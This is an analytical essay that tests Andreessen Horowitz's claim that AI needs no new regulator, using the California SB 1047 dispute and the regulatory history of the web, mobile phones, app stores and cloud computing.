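# Andreessen Horowitz's argument that AI needs no new regulator because the web, mobile and cloud had none

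## What Andreessen Horowitz argues

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a Silicon Valley venture capital firm. Since 2024 its partners and officers have argued that the United States should govern artificial intelligence as it governed earlier computing, by letting people build, applying existing law to anyone who does harm with the result, and writing new rules only for dangers that have proved both real and new. Their case rests largely on the history of platform shifts, which are changes in the kind of computing that most new products run on, such as the moves to the web, smartphones and cloud services. American companies did very well in these shifts, and the firm partly credits the absence of rules on building.

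The argument depends on a distinction between regulating use and regulating development. A law regulates use when it holds people liable for harmful things they do with a technology, whatever tool they chose. It regulates development when it places duties on those who build the technology, whether or not any harm has occurred. A law on development need not create a new regulator (a public body for one technology) or a licensing regime, under which nobody may build, sell or export a thing until an authority has approved it. So "no regulation", "no new regulator" and "no licence needed to build" are three different claims about the past, and the firm does not make the first in any of its main texts.

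The firm has money at stake. In August 2024, it told a California senator that its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI development firms (a16z, 2024). That December, Martin Casado, a general partner and a leading voice for the argument, said, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*).

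### Licensing proposals and SB 1047

The talk of licences came from inside the industry. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, pleaded with Congress to regulate AI at a hearing in May 2023, according to Goldman's *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (2024). In the a16z podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated?* (2026), Matt Perault, now the firm's head of AI policy, recalled that Altman was testifying and Brad Smith of Microsoft was talking about licensing regimes and an international agency like those for nuclear technology. Jai Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal officer, said on the same podcast that the real eye-opener was President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order singled out models by the computing power behind them and raised doubts about open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Ramaswamy saw both as breaks with the way the country had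 regulated software.

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the California legislature in February 2024. It covered only frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which it defined as those that took both more than 10^26 arithmetical operations and more than $100 million in computing costs to train. The dispute with a16z concerns the version of 3 July 2024. In that version, California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) required a developer, before training began, to protect the model against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down fully, and write a safety and security protocol with specific tests. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure doing at least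 $500 million of damage. Releasing the model was illegal if the risk was unreasonable. Every year a senior officer had to certify compliance, under penalty of perjury, to a new Frontier Model Division within the state government.

These duties were fairly heavy, but the bill did not require a licence. Developers judged the risk themselves, and no official had to approve a model before training or release. Four professors who supported the bill stressed this in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024). Ramaswamy did not call the bill a licensing scheme either.

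For most of its life, SB 1047 included a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Wiener removed it in amendments of 15 August 2024, which Calvin describes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The amendments gave the Division's main tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency and removed the perjury penalty. The bill kept a Board of Frontier Models, which grew from five members to nine. Under the text that the California Legislature passed on 28 and 29 August, the board had to approve the agency's regulations before they took effect. The bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September therefore still included a small new public body, but a much more limited one than the firm had opposed in June and July.

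### The exchange of letters

In late June, a16z published an open letter predicting, as Goldman quotes it, that the bill would stifle open-source development and chill investment and small business. *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), an interview with a16z general partner Anjney Midha, explains the reasoning more clearly. Midha compared AI models to databases and called them neutral tools. He said they may let criminals work faster and at larger scale, but the methods of attack (phishing, deepfakes, misinformation) are not new. He argued that the law should target malicious users and that there should be "zero liability at the model layer".

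Midha's other objection was that, as algorithms improve and computing gets cheaper, the bill's thresholds would in a few years cover small companies as well as large ones. His interviewer added that a Macintosh G4 from the 1990s would have counted as a national security threat under the bill's parameters. Ramaswamy later made a more careful version of this comparison, using that decade's export controls and today's smartphones.

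The worry that the threshold would age is sound, but it doesn't support Midha's conclusion that the bill would have covered startups. If algorithms become more efficient, capable models need fewer operations and fall below the 10^26 line, so the bill may have missed dangerous models. Cheaper computing pushes more models over that line, but it also pushes their cost under $100 million, and the bill covered only models that exceeded both thresholds. The comparison with old computers confuses operations per second with total operations. Ramaswamy's letter gives the iPhone 14 a speed of 15.8 trillion operations per second; at that rate the phone would need about 200,000 years to reach 10^26.

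On 1 July, Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* to the firm and the startup incubator that had joined it in opposing his bill. He denied that the bill required permission or a licence, or that it broke new ground on liability. People can already sue the developer of a model that harms them under tort law, the general law of civil wrongs, whereas his bill let only the Attorney General sue, and only over the largest models. An honest but wrong forecast could not send anyone to jail, because perjury means knowingly lying. The large laboratories had already promised the White House that they would do the testing. Wiener overstated one point when he wrote that the state could sue only if a catastrophe followed. The bill did not limit civil penalties to violations that cause harm or an imminent threat until it was amended in August.

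Some of the complaints about drafting in Ramaswamy's fourteen-page answer of 2 August were right. Wiener had said that the shutdown duty covered only models still in the developer's control, but the July text did not include that limit for the original model. The final text added it. The July text also set no minimum cost for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and the August amendments added a floor of $10 million. Other complaints were weaker. Ramaswamy wrote that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law, but the main duties fell on "developers", defined in the bill as people who trained such a model or fine-tuned one with a very large amount of computing.

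Ramaswamy and Wiener started from different views of liability. Ramaswamy argued that tort law barely reaches software makers, because a contract usually governs their relationship with the user and courts then bar negligence claims for purely economic loss. That is a fair account of a customer's lost profits, but it applies much less to death, injury or harm to people who never signed a contract, which is what Wiener had in mind. Ramaswamy also argued that a law aimed at AI would add little, because federal law already makes it a crime to create weapons of mass destruction or to mount large cyberattacks.

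In a passage on companies leaving California, Ramaswamy wrote that regulation at the developer level is "effectively non-existent" in the current regulation of the tech industry, and that law typically applies when a technology reaches consumers. He called this a historical source of American success because businesses could research, develop and publish largely free of regulation until they released their products to the public. He added that, to the firm's knowledge, no government had ever made software developers certify, under penalty of perjury, the risks of an unreleased product.

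This claim covers only the stage before release, is qualified by the word "largely", and is compatible with a great deal of regulation afterwards. It also has almost no evidence behind it. The one footnote concerns product liability, which applies only once a company sells or distributes the product, and Ramaswamy did not examine any earlier technology to show that it succeeded because of freedom before release.

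### From one bill to a general rule

After the veto, the argument no longer relied on details specific to California. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, which Fortune (2024) published in mid-December, Casado (2024) built it around the idea of marginal risk. He defines this as a new class of risk that requires a "paradigmatic shift in policy", a stricter definition than the one most readers would assume, which is the risk a new technology adds to what existing technology already makes possible. His two examples from the early internet are the computer worm and what he calls vulnerability asymmetry, the discovery that a country relying more on computers than its rivals was also more exposed to attack. He wrote that policymakers should depart from the existing regime only once they understand AI's marginal risks, and that the discussion so far consisted of research questions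 and hypotheticals.

If AI made an old kind of fraud ten times as common, that would be a large marginal risk in the ordinary sense but arguably none at all in Casado's. Midha's remark about old attacks at greater speed and scale fits Casado's stricter definition, which makes the firm's test for new rules considerably harder to pass.

A month later Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, made the same argument to state legislatures as they opened their sessions. He wrote that murder is a crime whatever the weapon, and that lawmakers don't create a separate regime for how hammers are made. No single law governs how computers are built, and the protocols underneath the internet carried no regulatory duties. Existing law on fraud, civil rights, antitrust and deceptive trade practices has no exception for AI. Enforcers may lack capacity, so Perault proposed training prosecutors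 and helping agencies share information.

Hammers are a convenient example, because governments do regulate how companies build some machines, such as cars and aircraft. Perault raised this point on the a16z podcast in January 2026, speaking for an imagined policymaker. Casado replied that the rules depend on where a computer ends up, so aviation rules apply to one in an aeroplane. That is true, but aviation rules bind the manufacturer before an aircraft carries passengers, so a rule that Casado assigns to the deployment environment can closely resemble a rule on development.

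The fullest statement of the historical case is in the podcast. Ramaswamy's best example is malware. He said that in the United States it is a crime to send out malware to compromise other people's computers, but not to write it, because security testers need much the same code. He also recalled the fight over encryption, in which law enforcement wanted back doors and technologists refused. Online commerce now depends on the encryption that resulted. Casado said that when the internet brought attacks nobody had seen before, some of them on critical infrastructure, people studied what had changed and then made policy, and nobody proposed to stop working on the internet. He spoke of platform shifts in the plural, but the internet is the only one he discussed in detail.

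Casado also gave a reason for trusting precedent over clever reasoning. He said very smart people had argued against open-source models because they would help China, and China then took the lead in open-source models anyway. He estimated that about 80 percent of the startups he sees that use an open model use a Chinese one. This is shaky evidence against regulating development, and Casado himself warned against blaming regulation alone. He attributed American caution partly to fear of copyright suits, and copyright is the kind of existing, general law the firm wants to rely on.

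### The argument restated

Put together from these texts, and in the strongest form they allow, the argument runs as follows.

1. Earlier platform shifts also brought new dangers, some of them grave.
2. Policymakers let development go on, found out what was new about the danger, and then wrote rules to fit. This worked well enough for safety and very well for American industry.
3. The body of law that came out of this already binds AI. Nobody gets a pass on fraud, hacking or discrimination for having used a model.
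4. Rules on development are a poor instrument. They need a definition of AI, and every definition so far has dated quickly. Their costs fall hardest on firms without lawyers, and they do little to stop criminals.
5. Nobody has yet shown that AI carries a risk different in kind from those of existing computer systems.
6. The present balance between innovation and safety is the product of decades of trade-offs that are hard to foresee by reasoning alone, so whoever wants to depart from it bears the burden of proof.
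7. Therefore, until someone meets that burden, lawmakers should enforce existing law against harmful uses, fill any gaps with technology-neutral laws, and leave development alone.

The argument can hold even if the web and the smartphone were regulated, but only if policymakers waited, as the second premise claims, and the wait helped. The fifth premise is equally important, because the firm accepts that new risks justify new rules. Casado supports that premise by citing Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist and security researcher who, he says, calls marginal risk an open research question. But Song does not draw his conclusion from it. According to Brice's summary, the proposal she co-wrote asks for greater transparency about how companies design and develop AI, which would impose a duty on developers if it became law.

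The burden of proof in the sixth premise is reasonable when mistakes are easy to correct. Ramaswamy said in the podcast that one has to deal with risks as they emerge. That was possible with worms and online fraud, because the early cases were survivable and taught people what to do. Wiener's bill was about events that might kill a great many people the first time they happened. Someone who thinks such events are likely enough to plan for will want to put the burden elsewhere, and the history of the internet can't settle that disagreement.

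### What the firm concedes

Ramaswamy called it a canard that the firm wants no regulation, and the record supports him. Casado said in the podcast that computer systems already come with a robust body of regulation. In his 2024 article he praised particular measures, including the extension of lawful intercept to computer systems and the restriction of chip exports, whose results he called limited but likely positive. Lawful intercept lets police with legal authority tap communications, and in practice it puts a duty on whoever builds the network. Export controls work by licensing sales abroad. So Casado does not object to every duty on builders, or even to every licence, though he rejects back doors in phones and attempts to "regulate math".

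He also leaves room for rules on AI development. In December 2024 he told the audience that developer liability, the feature of SB 1047 he disliked most, was maybe worth doing for AI, but that it departed from 30 to 40 years of policy. In 2026 he said that the law should forbid any particular method of building AI that proved damaging, and that a system its makers could not contain would be "an entirely new thing" and might call for a different conversation. Ramaswamy said much the same about knowingly building Skynet, the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Casado maintained that nobody had shown any such risk.

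## The web

The firm describes the core of the web accurately. No American agency licensed websites or browsers, and nobody needed approval to publish a page or open an online shop. As Perault says, no regulatory duties attached to the protocols that computers use to exchange data: TCP/IP for moving data between networks, HTTP for web pages and SMTP for email. Oxman (1999), a lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies and broadcasters, wrote in *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet* that nobody owns the Internet Protocol, licenses its use or restricts access to it. The states mostly kept out too. In a16z's *Beyond Preemption*, an interview that Perault conducted, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute says that America had 50 state utility commissions for telephones but never 50 state internet bureaus.

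However, the web ran over telephone lines, and since the 1960s an existing regulator had been setting terms for the companies that owned those lines. The web also relied on a liability rule that Congress wrote for it, and on encryption that companies could not export without a licence.

### What the 1992 Act did

Perault's one example of a statute is the Scientific and Advanced-Technology Act of 1992, which he says facilitated the internet boom without burdening TCP/IP. That is true, but the Act is an odd choice because most of it sets up grants for two-year colleges to train technicians, with $35 million authorised for each of two years. The relevant part is one sentence in section 4, which let the National Science Foundation (NSF) support researchers' access to networks that also carried a good deal of other traffic, as long as that traffic tended to make the networks more useful for research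 and education.

The NSF wanted this freedom because it paid for NSFNET, the backbone that joined American research networks. Its *acceptable use policy* ruled out advertising and most for-profit activity on that backbone. Commercial carriers were already working around the policy through the Commercial Internet Exchange, which they formed in 1991 and whose members swapped traffic of any kind, as Kapor (1992) told Congress. The NSF had also begun to relax the policy. Curran (2015), in *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, recalls that several months after a 1991 policy change, staff handling new connections learned they could assume a company was joining in support of research. Purely commercial networks were still not supposed to send their traffic over NSFNET.

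In December 1993 Stephen Wolff of the NSF wrote on a mailing list that the agency was using its new authority to hand ordinary long-distance traffic over to private carriers. The points where the carriers' networks met would treat all traffic alike. Wolff (1993) said the agency had "all but done away with" the old policy rather than updating it.

The Act loosened the conditions under which a government agency could spend money on networks. It did not settle whether to regulate protocols, and a bill on technician training would have been an unlikely place to do so. It is a fair example of government stepping back, though the government had paid for the network.

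### How phone rules let internet providers start

The more serious omission is telephone regulation. In the mid-1990s most households that used the internet dialled in over a phone line, and the company that owned the line usually had no local competitor. Whether someone could start selling internet access in 1995 depended on three sets of FCC decisions.

Her customers needed modems, which turn a computer's data into signals that a phone line can carry. For decades AT&T, which then ran most of the national phone system, had forbidden customers to attach equipment it had not supplied. In 1968 the FCC struck down that ban in the Carterfone case, which concerned a device for linking two-way radios to the phone network. Customers could now attach anything that did not harm the network. The phone companies were slow to comply, so in 1975 the FCC adopted technical standards, known as Part 68, for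 the equipment they had to accept. Oxman thinks the internet probably could not have developed without these standards.

She also had to rent phone lines from a company that might want to sell internet access itself. The FCC dealt with this conflict in the Computer Inquiries, a series of proceedings that began in 1966. In 1971 it left data processing over phone lines unregulated, but required phone companies that wanted to sell it to do so through a separate affiliate and to serve the affiliate's competitors on equal terms. In 1980 the FCC distinguished more clearly between "basic" service, which only carries information, and "enhanced" service, which processes or stores it. Internet access counted as enhanced, so the FCC did not regulate it. Later in the 1980s the FCC began to replace the separate affiliate with accounting and access rules, but phone companies still had to sell basic service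 to rival providers at published rates. According to an article from the Cato Institute, the court order that broke up AT&T went further and forbade the new local phone companies to provide information services at all.

Long-distance companies paid local phone companies an access charge for every minute of a call. In 1983 the FCC exempted enhanced service providers from this charge and treated them as ordinary business customers. An entrepreneur starting a dial-up provider could therefore rent business lines, connect them to a bank of modems, and receive calls all day without a per-minute charge. Most nearby customers could reach her with an unmetered local call, and she could offer unlimited use for a flat fee of about $20 a month. By 1999 the United States had more than 6,000 dial-up providers.

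Oxman contrasts this with Britain, where users paid by the minute for local calls and went online less. The comparison somewhat overstates the FCC's role, because Americans had flat-rate local calling long before the exemption. But per-minute access charges would have made a flat fee very hard to offer.

In *Amendments of Part 69*, the FCC said that it had not meant exemptions like this one to be permanent, and it had already ended several. According to a later ruling, *Common carrier services*, the agency kept this one in 1997 to avoid disrupting an industry still taking shape. Blair Levin, who was chief of staff at the FCC in those years, says of the internet in the a16z interview, "We didn't regulate it, but we regulated on behalf of it." He says the local phone companies pressed members of Congress to make the FCC allow the charges. Steve Case, who ran America Online (AOL), started a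 campaign that sent Congress about 400,000 emails, and Levin hints that the FCC had encouraged him. The campaign gave the agency the political cover to refuse the phone companies.

Levin also corrects the common idea that the Telecommunications Act of 1996 simply deregulated. Its central bargain let local phone companies enter long-distance and video markets if they opened their networks to competitors, and the FCC had to conduct 110 rulemakings to carry it out. The Act said little about the internet, apart from its provisions on indecency and liability. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) argues that the Act's lesson for AI is that an expert agency should watch how powerful companies behave at bottlenecks. Levin also wants a digital regulator, but he would have it replace the FCC.

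Thierer draws the opposite lesson from the same events. He says the best results came where Congress left things alone, as it mostly did with computing, and the worst in local telephony, where officials managed the details and the parties spent years in court. He has a point about the litigation, but the freedom of the internet providers depended on restrictions on the phone companies, so the unregulated part of the system can't show what would have happened without the regulated part. Werbach (2005), in *The Federal Computer Commission*, argues directly that the privatised internet needed no regulation of its own because the FCC already regulated the network underneath.

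Oxman and Werbach both wrote papers for the FCC, so they might be expected to think well of it. Blevins (2016), in *The FCC and the "Pre-Internet"*, is more sceptical about the Computer Inquiries. He argues that the final rules of 1980 mostly reflected growth already under way, and that less famous decisions had done more by making AT&T accept competitors, outside equipment and the resale of its lines. He disputes which FCC actions deserve the credit, but he too concludes that the open internet depended on aggressive enforcement, though only against the owners of the physical network.

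Under Part 68, manufacturers had to register equipment before it could be plugged into the phone network, and Werbach notes that at first only the FCC could grant the registration. The agency also limited the stray radio signals that personal computers give off. The machines people used to reach the web had to meet federal technical standards, though Perault is right that no single law regulates how computers are built. These burdens were light, and the industry grew quickly under them.

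### Section 230 and the liability shield

Section 230, which Congress passed as part of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, shields online services from most liability for what their users post. In 1991 a federal court refused to hold CompuServe, an early online service, responsible for a defamatory newsletter that it carried but did not review. In 1995 a New York court treated a competitor, Prodigy, as the publisher of an anonymous user's post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. A service could therefore increase its legal risk by moderating. Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote Section 230 to remove that risk. Under the law, a service is not treated as the publisher of what somebody else posts, and it can moderate in good faith without losing its protection. Federal criminal law and intellectual property law still apply.

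*Zeran v. America Online* (1997) showed how broadly Section 230 protected online services. Someone posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and listed Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran, who was not involved, received many abusive calls and death threats. He asked AOL to remove the posts, but new ones kept appearing. Under ordinary defamation law, a distributor such as a bookseller can be liable once it knows what it is distributing. The federal appeals court held that Section 230 ruled out this liability too, because a service that could be sued for leaving up a post after a complaint would have an incentive to delete whatever anyone complained about. Zeran never found out who wrote the posts, so he could not sue that person instead.

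Thierer calls Section 230 a momentous accident, because it survived when the Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules that Congress had passed alongside it. But Congress chose its content deliberately, and the statute declares a policy of preserving a free market for the internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". The FCC quoted those words in *Restoring Internet Freedom* (2017), when it moved to undo its utility-style rules for internet providers.

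The legal scholar Anupam Chander builds on this in *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014), arguing more broadly that American lawmakers and judges changed the law in the 1990s to favour internet companies. Section 230 protected them from claims over users' speech, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 gave them a safe harbour if they removed infringing material on request, and privacy law imposed few requirements. Companies in Europe and Asia faced greater legal risks. A comparison between countries can't separate the effect of law from that of venture capital, a huge home market or an early start. Still, it's easy to see why investors would rather fund a site that hosts users' posts in a country where those posts can't make it liable for defamation.

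Section 230 partly supports the firm's argument. The person who posts something harmful is still liable, and the company that supplied the tool usually isn't, which is close to what Midha wants for AI models. But it is a poor example of existing law being good enough, because existing law was what worried the industry, and Congress replaced it with a special rule. Congress acted within nine months of the Prodigy decision, before most of the companies that would benefit had been founded, rather than waiting to see what was new. Following that model for AI would mean passing a statute early to reduce developers' liability. Zeran's experience also shows that holding the wrongdoer liable under general law helps a victim only if somebody can find the wrongdoer.

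### Export licences for encryption and computers

The clearest licensing regime in the web's history covered encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Browsers use it to protect credit card numbers. For most of the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes. An American company could write it and sell it at home without permission, but needed a licence to send it abroad. Products with short keys could get export approval quickly. Netscape, which Marc Andreessen co-founded fifteen years before he co-founded a16z, therefore shipped a browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and one with 40-bit keys abroad.

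Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values (about 1.1 trillion) and a 128-bit key has 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38), so the domestic version had roughly 3 × 10^26 times as many keys. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a 40-bit Netscape session by trying one key after another. It took him eight days on about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. At the same rate, a similar search against the 128-bit version would have taken around 7 × 10^24 years.

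The rules also came close to regulating development. Putting encryption source code on the internet could count as exporting it, so a researcher might need a licence to publish. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued, and in 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges found that this requirement violated the First Amendment. The full court agreed to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules first. From January 2000 companies could export most retail encryption products, whatever the key length, after a single government review. Much software still contained the old weak ciphers, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and servers into using them.

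Fast computers had a similar history. a16z's August 2024 letter says that export controls in the 1990s "banned" the sale of supercomputers to certain countries, but the congressional report it cites in a footnote describes a licensing system. The threshold was a speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. For military buyers in countries such as China and Russia, it was 2,000 in 1996, and by 2002 the government had raised it to 190,000 because ordinary machines kept overtaking it. The letter's figure for the iPhone 14 comes to 15.8 million in roughly the same units, and the comparison is sound because both numbers are speeds. The export formula would discount the iPhone's number, since phone chips do much of this work at low precision, but the phone would still be far above the threshold.

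These licences can reasonably be read in two ways. Licensing was in force during the web's fastest years of growth and covered encryption, which online commerce needed, so the web did not succeed without any licensing. American companies still came to dominate it. But the licences also left foreign customers with weak security, did little to stop foreigners from writing strong encryption themselves, and relied on numerical thresholds that hardware soon made obsolete. This history gives good support to the firm's warning about fixed technical thresholds. However, the firm's best evidence comes from a licensing regime that did exist, and that the government was able to loosen when it stopped making sense.

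### Privacy and antitrust

Congress did least on privacy. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires operators of websites aimed at children under 13, and operators who know that a user is under 13, to get a parent's consent before collecting most personal information from the child. The duty applies whether or not the child is harmed. Congress gave enforcement mainly to an existing agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). For adults, the FTC has relied largely on its general power over unfair and deceptive practices, beginning with a case against the web-hosting service GeoCities in 1998.

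This is close to the model the firm recommends. Its weakness is that a company that says little about how it uses data has few promises to break. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive act under that power. It obtained $5 billion from Facebook in 2019 because Facebook had violated an earlier order.

As of late 2026 the United States still has no general federal privacy statute. In a quarter of a century, Congress has not passed one, which left the job to the states and produced the kind of patchwork that Thierer fears for AI. California passed its own statute in 2018, and in 2020 its voters created the California Privacy Protection Agency, the first American agency devoted to privacy. The agency covers personal data in general, not just data collected on the web, but it exists largely because of what online companies do.

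Antitrust law was more forceful. In 1998 the Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft for using its Windows monopoly to suppress the browser made by Netscape, Andreessen's own company. In 2001 a federal appeals court threw out an order to split Microsoft in two but upheld the finding that it had illegally maintained its monopoly. The settlement made Microsoft share technical information with competitors and stop retaliating against computer makers that promoted rival software. The case applied existing law, as Andreessen Horowitz would want. It also affected product design, because the court counted the way Microsoft had mixed browser code with Windows code among its illegal acts.

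Christian Catalini, an outside author, argues in a16z crypto's *Forget antitrust, regulate to let tech disrupt itself* that none of this beat Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer. He says Explorer lost when the world moved to mobile and Microsoft missed the change. The dates don't fit that account very well. The web analytics company StatCounter put Explorer below half of worldwide browser use by September 2010, when phones accounted for only a few percent of web traffic. Explorer had been losing desktop users to Firefox and Chrome for years. It is much harder to establish whether the court case gave those rivals room to grow or they would have won anyway. Catalini also writes that governments can regulate too late as well as too early, and he wants a new regulatory framework to help open protocols compete with the big platforms.

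## Mobile phones, cloud computing and social media

Smartphones needed no new regulator because they are radios, and the United States has licensed radio since 1912. The FCC took over licensing in 1934 and decides who may transmit on which frequencies. A company that runs a mobile network without a licence breaks federal law, even if it causes no interference.

### Licences for networks and handsets

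Engineers at Bell Labs outlined cellular telephony in 1947, and Motorola demonstrated a handheld phone in 1973. The first commercial American network didn't open until October 1983, largely because the FCC took so long to decide how much spectrum to release and who should get it. The economists Jeffrey Rohlfs, Charles Jackson and Tracey Kelly estimated in 1991 that the delay had cost the country about $86 billion. The figure is rough because it depends on a guess about how quickly people would have bought the phones of the 1970s. Still, the delay is probably the best evidence in the history of mobile for the firm's case against licensing.

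The FCC issued two licences in each area, one to the local phone company and one to a competitor. In the largest cities it chose the competitor by comparing applications at hearings. The hearings were slow, so it turned to lotteries, which attracted speculators who had no plan to build a network and sold the licences on. In 1993 Congress let the FCC hold auctions instead. In the main auction design, bidding on many licences stays open at once over many rounds, so a company can watch prices and put together a set of neighbouring areas.

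The FCC attaches conditions to some spectrum licences. Before an auction in 2008, it required the winner of one block to let customers use any compatible device and any application, much as its Carterfone decision had done for wired phones forty years earlier. Verizon won most of that block for nearly $5 billion.

Handsets also need approval before they can be sold in the United States. A laboratory must test the phone, and a certification body working under FCC rules must authorise it. The tests check that the phone keeps to its assigned frequencies and that the user's body absorbs no more than 1.6 watts of radio power per kilogram of tissue. When Steve Jobs unveiled the iPhone in January 2007, Apple had to state that the FCC had not yet authorised the phone and that it could not be sold until it was authorised. Approval came in May, and the phone went on sale in June. This was a full licensing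 regime, although a quick and narrow one. The FCC did not examine the phone's software or consider how people might use it.

The FCC also regulated emergency calls, under rules it began to issue in 1996. Carriers must connect 911 calls even from phones without a subscription, and must tell the emergency services roughly where the caller is. For phones that work out their own position, the early standard required accuracy within 50 metres for two-thirds of calls and within 150 metres for 95 percent. To meet it, several carriers put GPS receivers in their handsets before most customers had any use for them.

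A defender of the firm could fairly answer that licences made sense for mobile networks because radio spectrum is scarce, and that they would not make sense for software, which isn't scarce. But if mobile networks needed licences, the smartphone's success can't be evidence of what happens without them.

### Apps and the companies that approve them

The firm's account fits apps much better. Developers didn't need a government licence to publish an app, with a few exceptions such as medicine. The Food and Drug Administration treats an app as a medical device if it does the job of one, and Apple needed the agency's clearance for the Apple Watch's heart-rhythm feature in 2018. This is what Casado means when he says that the rules depend on where a computer is used.

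App developers did need permission from a company, however. Apple has reviewed every app in its App Store since the store opened in 2008, and most iPhone users in the United States can't install apps any other way. Google also reviews the apps in its own store, though Android users can install software from elsewhere. Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, credits the American internet boom to "permissionless innovation" (McCune (2025), in *The Precautionary Empire*), but iPhone developers needed Apple's approval, and Apple charged a commission of up to 30 percent. Governments have spent years arguing over how far Apple's power over apps should go.

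The longest American dispute began in August 2020, when Epic Games added its own payment system to the game Fortnite, Apple removed the game and Epic sued. The trial judge rejected Epic's federal antitrust claims but found that Apple had broken California law by stopping developers from steering users to other ways to pay. She ordered Apple to allow links to them. Apple allowed the links but charged a 27 percent commission on purchases made within seven days of a click. The judge held Apple in contempt in April 2025 and banned any commission on those purchases, according to The Next Web's *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over the App Store contempt finding*. In December an appeals court upheld the contempt finding but said Apple could charge something for its necessary costs. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed in June 2026 to hear one of Apple's questions, on the contempt finding, and will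 hear argument on 11 January 2027, according to its docket in *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026).

The federal government's case is at an earlier stage. In March 2024 the Justice Department and a group of states accused Apple of illegally maintaining a smartphone monopoly, partly by blocking "super apps" that bundle many services and by restricting rival digital wallets and smartwatches. A judge refused to dismiss the case in June 2025, and Newsday said the timetable could bring a trial in 2027. By July 2026 the two sides were in early settlement talks, there was no trial date, and Apple had opened its payment chip and allowed cloud-streaming apps, according to The Next Web's *Apple is in early settlement talks with the DOJ* (2026). Mendes (2026) reported in *Apple and DOJ at impasse over document cutoff in antitrust lawsuit* that in October they were still arguing about how recent the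 documents Apple hands over must be.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act of 2022 set rules in advance for "gatekeepers", very large companies that stand between businesses and their customers. The European Commission named Apple a gatekeeper in September 2023, and in July 2026 an EU court upheld that status for the App Store and the iPhone's operating system (Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Apple's actions regarding its designation as a gatekeeper* (2026)). In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere (JURIST's *European Commission fines Apple and Meta €700M for breaching Digital Markets Act* (2025)). Apple appealed in July 2025.

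Neither approach required a new regulator. The Commission enforces the European law, and the American cases apply existing law to conduct that has already done damage, which is the sort of regulation the firm recommends. But those cases are very slow. The Justice Department sued almost sixteen years after the App Store opened, too late to help a startup that was paying 30 percent in 2010. McCune himself complains that a few big companies decide what people can see and publish online.

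### Cloud computing

Amazon began renting out storage and computing power over the internet in 2006, and no authority had to approve the service. Cloud computing fits the firm's account best of all the platform shifts, because providers were free to start, existing law covered much of what went wrong, and governments added rules for particular sectors once those sectors depended on the cloud.

The 2019 theft of data from the bank Capital One shows how existing law applied to cloud computing. A former Amazon employee broke into records that the bank kept on Amazon's cloud and took the details of about 100 million Americans. A jury convicted her of fraud and hacking in 2022. The bank's federal regulator fined Capital One $80 million, and no regulator fined Amazon. So the law punished those who had misused the cloud or used it carelessly. But the fine was for failing to assess the risks properly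 before moving to the cloud, a duty that applied before any harm occurred.

The first special rules for cloud services covered sales to the federal government. Since 2011 the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has set a common security standard for cloud services that hold federal data. A provider puts security controls in place, more than 300 for data of moderate sensitivity, and usually has an independent assessor test them. An agency then decides whether to authorise the service, and monitoring continues afterwards. Congress wrote the programme into law in 2022.

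HIPAA, a 1996 law, limits what hospitals and insurers may do with patients' records. Rules issued in 2013 clarified that a company storing these records for a hospital must protect them too, and in 2016 the health department confirmed that this includes cloud providers that hold only encrypted data and have no key. The department enforces the rules through investigations and fines, and does not approve cloud products in advance. In 2016, a university hospital in Oregon paid $2.7 million to settle a case that partly concerned patient records it had put on a cloud service without the required contract.

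Financial regulators worried instead that many banks might fail together if one technology provider did. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities directly oversee "critical" technology suppliers. In November 2025 they designated nineteen, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM and SAP, as well as companies that few people think of as cloud providers, such as Bloomberg and Deutsche Telekom. The authorities can demand information, inspect sites and issue recommendations. They can fine a supplier that refuses to cooperate up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover per day for up to six months. National regulators can ultimately make banks stop using a supplier that ignores a recommendation.

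In 2023 Britain gave its Treasury a similar power to designate suppliers, and the Bank of England and the financial regulators brought their rules into force in January 2025. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted British banking apps and the tax authority's website for several hours. A year after the rules took effect, a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any firms.

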